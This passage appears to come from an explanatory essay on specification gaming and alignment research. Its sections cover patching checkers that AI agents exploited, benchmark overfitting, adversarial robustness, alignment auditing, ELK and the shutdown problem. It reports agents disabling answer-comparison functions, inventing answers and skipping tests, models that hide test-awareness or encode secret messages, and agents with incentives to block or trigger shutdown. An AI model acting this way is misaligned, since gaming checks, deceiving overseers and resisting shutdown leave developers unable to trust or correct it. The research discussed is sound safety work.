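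The patches had also excluded every legitimate program in the evaluation, a problem that would not have shown up in tests of the attacks alone. The loop had tested the patches against only one known solution, which did not use a standard feature that the other programs needed. The researchers had a model loosen the patches responsible, after which more than 90% of honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

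Patching worked less well on a more varied set of 77 tasks, each with its own requirements. The success rate fell from 39% to 17% for attacks the stronger model devised, and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on known tricks. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improved the method and measured progress along the way. It first moved the checker into a separate workspace that the solver can't touch, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on 102 tasks. The table shows how a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did against each version.

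| Version of the checker | Attacks that succeed without seeing the checker | Attacks that succeed when the attacker can read it | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| in a separate workspace | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| after 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| after 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| after 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

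Moving to a separate workspace reduced the success rate of attackers who couldn't see the checker by more than all the later patches combined. The first five rounds of patching more than halved the remaining rate, but the next ten lowered it by only one percentage point. Attackers who could read the checker still succeeded most of the time, though less often at every stage. At the pace of the last five rounds, halving their success rate would take almost 60 more rounds.

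The slowdown may reflect the limits of the weaker model that wrote the patches, since work on a task could stop once that model found no more loopholes. If a stronger model had searched for loopholes during patching, the figures might have kept falling.

Zeng and colleagues also compared repeated patching with a single large repair, for which they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and patched the checker once. With the same safeguards for legitimate work, attackers who could read the checker succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after repeated patching. In one task, during repeated patching, the attacker disabled a function that compared answers, and then disabled its replacement. After the next repair, it turned to inventing answers and skipping tests. The single repair had left the original comparison function in place, and all three later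 attacks on that version succeeded, while all three on the repeatedly patched version failed.

New loopholes turned up after each patch, as the pessimistic argument predicts, but closing them still made the checker harder to exploit. Without the safeguards for legitimate work, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed at the end. Keeping a list of known good solutions helped but wasn't enough. One patched checker accepted all 11 solutions on the list but rejected a new legitimate one. The researchers caught this only because the loop also had an agent solve each patched task from scratch.

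These advantages are only partly available for alignment problems. In the coding tasks, the instructions stayed fixed while the checker changed, an AI judge could usually tell whether an agent had done the work, and legitimate solutions already existed. Someone posing an unsolved problem has no legitimate solutions to test a patch against, and may still be deciding what should count as a solution.

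Some tasks also have loopholes that no patch to the checker can close. Zhong and colleagues give the example of overwriting a file several times before deleting it, so its contents can't be recovered. Deleting the file without overwriting it leaves the same visible result in the test environment, so the checker can't distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with models that might behave well only during tests. They rejected models that showed more signs of recognising a test, but a model that recognised one and gave no sign of it would have passed.

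## What human research fields did with fixed targets

In the experiments above, AI agents had hours or days to look for loopholes. Human researchers have competed on some machine-learning benchmarks for a decade or more, often with careers or prize money at stake. If they exploited weaknesses in these benchmarks as the argument predicts, many of their methods should do well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere, but two large re-tests found little sign of this.

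### ImageNet with new photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Researchers write programs that classify photographs, and they compare the programs on a fixed test set. Many also adjust their programs until the score on that set improves, so a high score might reflect quirks of those particular photographs, a problem known as overfitting.

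In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original procedure closely, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period and asking at least ten paid workers whether each picture showed the right class. They then tested more than 60 existing classifiers on the new set.

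The programs typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous early one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A program that led another by 10 points on the old photographs led it by about 11 on the new ones. Overfitting should have shrunk the leads of later programs, which had more opportunity to adapt to the old photographs. The result was similar for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, where each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

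If the programs had not overfitted, something else must have lowered their scores. Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder. They drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates that differed only in how often workers had agreed that a photograph showed its class. Agreement averaged 71% for the original photographs.

| New test set | Average agreement among workers | Average change in accuracy |
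|---|---|---|
| agreement matched to the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| agreement of at least 70% for every photograph | 85% | −3.2 points |
| photographs with the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet the choice between them moved the average score by about 14 points.

The new test set was harder than the original, even though matching should have made them about equally hard. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Some unclear photographs got high agreement from ten workers by chance and entered the new set, just as a few fair coins in a large pile will land heads ten times in a row. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one.

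Correcting for this leaves about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. Overfitting could account for some of that remainder. Recht and colleagues also concede that their test would miss overfitting that inflated every program's score by the same amount.

### Kaggle's two leaderboards

The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions. During a competition, it publishes each entry's score on one part of the test set. It keeps the scores on the other part private until the end, when they decide the winner. Because the private part is held out, a gap between the two scores can show how far entrants adapted to the public part.

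*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 that scored plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was under 2 points and favoured the private score about as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but four had very little test data, and in the fifth the public and private test data differed systematically. Signs of overfitting were more common among the top tenth of entries, though the effect was typically less than 1 point.

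Roelofs and colleagues conclude that genuine progress was easier in these competitions than substantial overfitting. This is direct evidence against the argument's third premise, that unintended solutions are often easier to find than intended ones, at least when the unintended solution is overfitting.

Kaggle's incentives weaken the evidence somewhat, because entrants knew that the private scores would decide the prize and so had little to gain by fitting the public ones. ImageNet is a better test of whether researchers overfit when they can gain from it, because they published scores on the same photographs they had used for tuning.

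A few entrants did optimize for the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson contest with close to 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to climb the public leaderboard. The team finished first on that leaderboard and eighth on the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows the competitions with the largest average gaps between the public and private leaderboards, and warns that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Those competitions were chosen for their large gaps, so they don't contradict the finding that most gaps are small.

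More recent work also finds little harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each type of model, they tried 30 random settings at a time and chose the best by its score on either separate validation data or the test itself. Choosing by the test inflated the scores, usually by a small amount, and barely changed the ranking of model types as long as every type had the same advantage.

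The comparison becomes unfair when only some researchers tune on the test. Fregonara and colleagues cite a case in which one model, deliberately tuned this way, reached the top ranks of several leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

### Why reusing a test did so little harm

The size of the tests is part of the explanation. Suppose a program's true accuracy is 80%. On 10,000 random questions, its score has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the best of a hundred independent programs with that accuracy will score about 1 point too high. On 100 questions, the best will score about 10 points too high. Picking lucky runs, as some of the AI agents did, therefore inflates scores much more on a small or noisy test. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples.

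Some current benchmarks are far smaller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. By 2024, the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Another part of the explanation is that researchers extract surprisingly little information from a test. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, consider a researcher who submits 50 models and learns only whether each one sets a new record. If seven do, the records can occur in about 14 million different patterns, so the researcher can end up with at most that many different models.

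Choosing among all 14 million possible models leaves only limited room to overfit a test of 5,000 questions. The score of a single model chosen in advance is very likely to be within 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. For all 14 million models at once, the margin is only 4.7 points, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

Bertran and colleagues then tested AI research agents on eight data sets. Agents that received only this yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In another experiment, one agent developed a model with full scores, and a second agent, without access to the validation data, tried to rebuild it from a description of at most 32 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words). The rebuilt models largely matched the originals, so the original agents had mostly found ordinary good methods rather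 than quirks of the data.

The result changed when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the work from a short description. This rebuilding test flagged every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Someone who poses a scored problem could use the same test before accepting a winner.

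The protection may be weaker when a benchmark reports more than one ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that people now weigh accuracy, safety and cost differently, and each weighting produces its own ranking. Many more submissions can then set a record in at least one ranking, and every record reveals a little more about the hidden test.

### Overfitting and solving the wrong problem

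The silent model would pass all these checks. It states no falsehoods in reply to old or new questions, so its public and private scores would match exactly. A fresh agent could also rebuild it from a few-word description.

A method overfits when its score depends on the particular questions in the test. It solves the wrong problem when it would score just as well on other questions of the same kind, but the score leaves out what the poser cares about. Testing on new questions detects only overfitting. ImageNet and Kaggle therefore give good reason to think that a large fixed test can survive years of competition, but almost no evidence about whether researchers will exploit a badly chosen score. That evidence has to come from a field whose target drifted away from its purpose.

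### Small changes to images

In 2013, researchers reported that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a program misidentify it. Other researchers began looking for defences, partly because they worried that criminals might use such changes against real systems.

To compare defences, the field needed a threat model, a precise account of what an attacker can do. A common version lets the attacker change every colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Let *x* be an image with correct label *y*, and let *f* be the program. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the program is robust on that image when

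*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* whose entries are all between −8/255 and 8/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds.

The definition's clarity helps explain why it attracted so much work. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers that used rules of this kind, and complained that the rules had little to do with security. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the change to be invisible, and found no compelling example. Many papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead.

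The formula is also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes many colour values by far more than the limit. An attacker may not need to alter anything, since most programs already misidentify some ordinary photographs. Many defences made such errors more common, which arguably left the system less secure.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the measure as a toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions optimised the measure more or less directly and didn't seem to carry over. For example, the leading defence for images of handwritten digits had survived many attacks under the official rules. It failed on every image when the attacker could alter the background, even though the digits remained perfectly legible.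 This is close to what the argument predicts. But Goodfellow added that research on small changes could still be useful basic science, so some researchers may not consider a defence a failure just because it does nothing for security.

### Defences that failed their own definition

Many defences did not even satisfy the formula. Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers usually reported accuracy against the attacks they had tried. That accuracy was a proxy for robust accuracy, which was already a proxy for security.

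Stronger evaluations repeatedly lowered estimates of how well defences resisted adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partially, under the threat models used in the defences' own papers. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences, including some of these, that later work had found to be weaker than reported.

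Researchers responded by increasingly testing each defence against attacks designed specifically for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defences, nearly all of which had come with tailored tests, and defeated all 13. They had picked the 13 for variety, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail, but it does mean that the new standard, which resembled a patch, still let through much work that didn't meet the definition.

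Researchers continued to make real progress on the formula while stronger evaluation eliminated many false successes. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% the following year.

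Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the target was partly wrong. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power researchers used. In a small study, people also scored around 90% on the altered images, because about one in ten no longer matched its original label. An altered picture of a horse might no longer look like a horse, but the formula still counted "horse" as the only right answer. A program that classified the images exactly as people do would therefore lose about 10 points. The field took years to notice this wrong rejection because hardly any program was good enough for it to matter.

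### How the field judges itself now

Researchers in this field have since turned from image classifiers to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider robustness to small image changes still largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that the new problems are harder to define and solve, and that solutions are harder to evaluate. The 2026 conference version is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

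Defences for language models lack the exact goal that image defences had. They should stop attackers from obtaining harmful replies, but there is no formal definition of "harmful" and no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the replies. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can then score almost perfectly, even if it misses whatever the judge misses. Researchers also have to measure usefulness, to rule out defences that refuse everything, and usefulness is partly subjective.

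Rando and colleagues see little improvement in newer models' resistance to the strongest attacks, though they accept that typical attacks may now fail more often. They also discuss the more hopeful view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They want researchers to state whether a paper aims at practical security or scientific understanding. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the earlier one about images.

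That recommendation is surprising after the 2018 complaints, but both criticisms seem right: the precise target left out much of security, and the broader one is so vague that researchers can't agree on what counts as progress.

### Whether alignment auditing should have a score

Alignment researchers face the same choice. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a shared measure of progress for alignment auditing, which is the investigation of AI models for hidden goals or other worrying tendencies. Researchers would train models with known flaws, and AI agents would try to find them without being told what the flaws are. A new auditing tool would count as progress if it helped the agents succeed more often.

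Marks argues that without such a measure, newcomers don't know what to work on, researchers can't tell which approaches are succeeding, and a few prominent people end up directing the field. He contrasts this with research on neural network design, where everyone knows which number to improve and few people bother to game it. The ImageNet results support that point.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objects in the comments that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, "not to optimize on proxies that someone else has designed". He expects such proxies to be bad because the subject is still so confusing, and he thinks a bad metric is worse than none. He argues that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. For example, nobody could have specified a score for biology that would have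 led researchers to Darwin's theory.

Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, and says he is defending only one particular metric. He also thinks Ngo's argument would count against posing any concrete problem, even one without a score. In his view, solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove that an insight is real. The physicists of 1945 did this by producing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible.

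Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, worries that the flawed models will differ too much from the ones he fears most. Today's models are bad at concealing their aims, so provoking them often exposes those aims, but he doesn't expect that to work on the dangerous ones. Fabien Roger, who also commented, expects an auditing method to succeed almost always on some flawed models and almost never on others. If so, ImageNet is a poor comparison, because a program that did well on one set of photographs also did well on the next.

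Marks acknowledges that the metric isn't ready. When he wrote, there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and building it had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work. His team also had to use it to both develop and evaluate the agents. More test models, some of them held out, would reduce the risk of overfitting, but Greenblatt's objection would still stand if they all had the same unrealistic kind of flaw.

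Marks suggests having the agents audit models that companies have already released, to see whether they find problems that came to light only after release. One example is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. Marks's case would be much stronger if tools that score well on planted flaws also found these natural ones. If they didn't, the field would learn early that the planted-flaw score measures the wrong thing. Neither result would settle Greenblatt's worry about a model that hides its flaws well, since the test can include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

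## Two alignment problems put to outside researchers

An AI system that hides a flaw well has information that its overseers lack. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked how to train a system to report such information, and in 2022 opened the problem to anyone as a prize contest. ARC published summaries of most of the proposals it received, with its objections. The organisers of another contest, announced later that year, asked for AI agents that let people switch them off, and published the winning entries.

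### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. People approve the plan if the diamond stays on its pedestal in the predicted video.

They would also approve a plan in which someone steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. But the predictor could hardly predict that video correctly without representing the tampering. If people could ask whether the diamond is really there and get an honest answer, they would reject the plan. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to give that answer.

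The obvious method is to add a component called the reporter and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. This may not make it honest on harder questions, because two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, but if a thief fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

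ELK therefore contains a smaller version of the problem faced by people who pose alignment problems. The training score corresponds to the problem statement, and the human simulator is an unintended solution that scores well.

ARC's own problem statement is pass-or-fail. The new system must predict about as well as an ordinary one, with similar resources, and it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. This wording rules out the reply "perhaps" in the earlier example, because a model that knows the diamond is gone also knows that "no" is a better answer.

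The weak point is the word "knows", for which Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition. They leave the final decision to human judgement. To avoid arguments about borderline cases, they count only blatant failures, where the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the system's other predictions depend on the truth.

### Builders and breakers

ARC works on ELK by playing a game between a builder and a breaker:

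1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a possible world where it might fail, including how the predictor and the people reason.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should find in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training might find instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is impossible. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new story, and otherwise the builder needs a new method.

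The game resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, but people judge the counterexamples without a formal specification. The players don't have to run experiments, so they can try many methods in the time it would take to test one. A single possible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict rule because they fear a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after AI overtakes people, leaving little time to find another.

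Their report goes through nine rounds.

| The builder proposes to | The breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| train on questions people can answer confidently | the human simulator answers them perfectly |
| have the person who planned the tampering label the videos | the reporter simulates someone who checks for every trick a human could think of |
| use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | training may discover facts more cheaply than the assistants can explain them |
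| have people adopt the most predictive model of the world | that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| penalise complicated reporters | translating from a huge predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| penalise slow reporters | simulating a person may also be faster |
| penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video | what people will believe may become clear before what is true |
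| penalise reporters that work with many predictors | a simulator can check for the right predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
| penalise answers that are inconsistent across situations | a simulator can make its false answers consistent |

The penalties are patches to the training score. The breaker answers most of them with a simulator that differs just enough to avoid the penalty, an example of the nearest unblocked strategy. But ARC's problem statement stayed the same through all nine rounds, and the breaker rejected every method by the same standard.

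The rounds changed what the researchers thought was difficult. After the fourth round, they concentrated on how to match an AI's concepts with human ones when the AI may think in very different terms, a problem they call ontology identification.

### The prize contest

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win at least $5,000 without solving ELK if it handled every counterexample on a published list, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it. An especially promising idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000.

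ARC gave retroactive prizes for four people's earlier proposals and added the relevant counterexamples to its list, so later entrants had to handle them. It could also add more in the comments during the contest.

So ARC knowingly paid for solutions that fell short of its purpose, because it learned something from each one about what the next would have to overcome. This is a sensible way to gather information about loopholes. It also made a mistaken award fairly harmless, since a prize didn't mean that anyone considered the problem solved.

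The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but it awarded no $50,000 prize.

Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the organisers were surprised by how similar they were. The 197 proposals therefore contained far fewer than 197 independent ideas. These were the main groups:

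| Entrants proposed to | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video |
| penalise reporters that another AI could adapt to predict human beliefs | the simulator's code is too scrambled to adapt |
| reward answers that help another AI | the reporter hides a code in its answers |
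| penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes slightly | a tiny change in that state, like adding the word "not", may represent a large change in the world |
| limit how much of the predictor the reporter can use | it may take less information to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| compress the predictor's state first | the compression may itself rely on simulating a person |
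| alter the predictor so that one answer changes, and check whether the others still make sense | the reporter detects the alteration and describes an imaginary world to match |
| train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | a predictor may develop a new way of thinking that is easier to replace with simulation than to translate |
| let the predictor delegate work to a model of human reasoning | it can invent a situation that makes the model do useful calculations |

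Entrants suggested having another AI reconstruct the predictor's activity from the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when this worked. Honest answers would help the reconstruction, but the reporter could convey more by hiding a code in its phrasing, like the model that mentioned the bridges of Paris for yes and the museums for no. ARC thought the reporter could almost always do this, so it gave proposals with this weakness only an honourable mention.

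Other entrants blocked it by removing the phrasing or allowing only short answers, and by requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC's next counterexample was a reporter that gives consistent but false answers and hides its code in details nobody can check. An extreme example of such a detail is what is happening on the far side of the Moon, but many details of the room are just as uncheckable when someone may have tampered with the camera.

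ARC considered this a substantially more pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only the harder trick could defeat. It was also unsure whether its counterexample to compression was computationally feasible. These are the best signs of convergence in the ELK record, because they suggest the remaining loopholes were becoming harder to use.

In the mathematical model of patching, even an endless series of loopholes did little harm if each was half as easy to find as the one before. But under ARC's builder-breaker rule, one loophole is enough to reject a proposal, no matter how hard it is to find, so the game could continue long after the practical risk had become small.

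### ELK after the contest

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The contest didn't produce a solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to a more basic question, publishing a paper on how to formalise the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described this open problem as central to its approach to ELK.

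*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the problem. It defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. For example, a weather model that is uncertain whether the sun shone yesterday can still answer honestly by reporting its best guess from the temperature and rainfall.

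They then prove two results about training that rewards whatever an evaluator believes is right. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system becomes a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may still become a simulator, provided the training method does not favor any of the systems that are equally capable in training.

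This makes the human simulator counterexample precise and extends it to a class of methods. It does not rule out methods that look inside the system, which ARC had already told entrants they would probably need.

The formal version is more precise than ARC's wording, but it also leaves out ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this omission, which follows from their assumption that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A method could therefore satisfy their definition and still fail on the part of ELK that Christiano and colleagues focused on.

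| When | Revision | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ARC finds counterexamples to its first four methods | rejected solutions |
| 2021 | ARC focuses on matching the AI's concepts with human ones | clearer purpose |
| 2021 | ARC finds counterexamples to five kinds of penalty | rejected solutions |
| 2022 | the contest requires entries to handle a list of counterexamples | patch to the contest's wording |
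| 2022 | ARC lengthens the list after the retroactive prizes | patch to the contest's wording |
| 2022 | ARC finds counterexamples to the main groups of entries | rejected solutions |
| 2026 | Friedl and colleagues define honesty formally | patch to the wording |

### Five conditions for a shutdown button

The shutdown problem has a different history, because researchers repeatedly changed what a solution had to do. An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can usually achieve more while running. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They study a simple case in which the agent acts, people may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again.

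The agent maximises the expected value of a score *U*. The programmers already have a score *N* for normal work, which may be flawed, and a score *S* that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a *U* that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
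4. Any other agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *N*.

The simplest combination uses *N* if the button stays unpressed and *S* if someone presses it. But if shutting down is worth too little, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if shutting down is worth too much, the agent will try to get the button pressed. It might even do something harmful to make people switch it off.

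Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves, and asked how to make the AI indifferent to whether this happens. Soares and colleagues test a version of this idea that adds a compensating payment to *S*:

payment = expected *N* if nobody presses the button − expected *S* if someone does.

The agent recalculates the payment for each action it considers. If it expects 10 points from working and 2 from shutting down, the payment is 8, which makes working and shutting down both worth 10. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

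This satisfies condition 1, because the payment doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so the agent still does best by shutting down. It also satisfies condition 5, at least on one reading. Before the press, the agent behaves like one that maximises *N* and believes nobody will press the button.

It fails condition 4. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the button would take an extra minute. Leaving this out might lower *S* by 1,000 points, but the compensating term would rise by 1,000, so the agent won't spend even that minute.

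It also fails conditions 2 and 3, because of a trick that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose *N* is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected *N* without a press is now 10, and the payment makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent will build the arm. It will also remove an existing arm that presses the button after heads.

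Better reasoning about cause and effect might fix the trick with the coin, but condition 4 is harder to satisfy because it conflicts with condition 5. An agent that gives up any *N* to keep its machines obedient is no longer purely maximising *N*. Because the fault is in the list of conditions, no choice of *U* will remove it.

Soares and colleagues did not want to keep adding penalties for each kind of misbehaviour, because they expected an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers to look for methods that the definition of deception didn't cover. They used the button as a small model for learning how to build agents that have no incentive to resist correction, and didn't expect to attach literal buttons to real machines.

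### The contest and an impossibility proof

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) invited newcomers to work on the shutdown problem and on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For the shutdown problem, entrants could propose a solution, a more rigorous definition or a new way to think about it. The organisers thought neither problem was specified well enough for precise grading, so they relied on expert judges.

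One commenter, who has worked extensively on corrigibility, disagreed that the problem was open. They considered the technical side "mostly solved" and thought the remaining problem was getting companies to use the solutions. They listed papers with mathematical proofs, including several of their own, but noted that some constructions have the desired property only for part of an agent's life or under certain assumptions. Whether those papers solve the shutdown problem depends on which assumptions are acceptable given the problem's purpose.

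The two contests drew 118 submissions, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023). Seven won final prizes, four of them for the shutdown problem. The largest prize was $16,000, although up to $100,000 was available.

One winner, Maximilian Snyder, proved that no agent with coherent preferences can always meet two attractive conditions:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value.
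- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, even if the two actions carry different chances of shutdown.

These numbers illustrate the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

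The agent should prefer A to B, because the chance of shutdown is the same and A has the higher expected value. It should prefer B to C, because B is better whether or not the agent is shut down. For the same two reasons, it should prefer C to D and D to A, so its preferences would be circular.

Soares, one of the judges, suggested asking which of the two conditions each proposed solution gives up. The proof therefore rules out solutions and also helps the person posing the problem decide what they want.

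### Thornley's incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the $16,000 prize. His entry restated the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently.

This is shorter than the list of five conditions, and its requirements differ. An agent can be competent without maximising anything, so it can spend a minute keeping its machines obedient. The new statement also drops the requirement about other agents, although Thornley argued that training could produce agents that meet it. Most patches in the earlier examples made a statement stricter, but this one relaxes the statement to remove a conflict.

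Thornley also proved two theorems that apply to more kinds of agent than the 2015 results. Roughly, under certain assumptions, a more useful agent tries to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. Thornley proposed dropping one of these assumptions, that the agent's preferences are complete.

Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference. If she found them exactly equally attractive, an extra $100 from the law firm would make her choose law. If the $100 makes no difference, her preferences are incomplete, and this kind of lack of preference can survive small changes to the options. Utility indifference relies on exact equality, so it needs a constantly adjusted correction to the agent's utility.

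Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* suggests training agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, where length is the time until shutdown. The agents would still prefer better outcomes to worse ones among histories of the same length. An agent would get less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length, so it would learn to vary the lengths it chooses.

Real agents choose under uncertainty, so they need a further rule. Timestep Dominance is the core principle in an updated version of *The Shutdown Problem*. It says that an agent prefers one action to another if the first has at least as high an expected value for every possible shutdown time, and a higher one for at least one shutdown time.

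Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to block its shutdown button. If it doesn't block the button, early and late shutdown are equally likely, and it gets 4 points if shutdown is early and 10 if it is late. If it does block the button, it gets 3 or 9 points, but the chance of late shutdown rises to 90%. An agent that maximises expected value blocks the button, because doing so raises its expected value from 7 to 8.4. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance doesn't, because blocking leaves it worse off whether shutdown comes early or late.

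With only two possible shutdown times, this rule includes Snyder's second condition, so the agent has to give up the first. The rule doesn't require the agent to choose A over B in Snyder's problem, although A has the higher expected value. Timestep Dominance alone doesn't prevent managing the news either. In the coin example, the arm improves the outcome if the button stays unpressed and worsens it if the arm presses the button, so the rule doesn't rank either choice above the other. Thornley acknowledged in his entry that training a sufficiently general preference against such tricks might be hard.

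### Objections to the proposal

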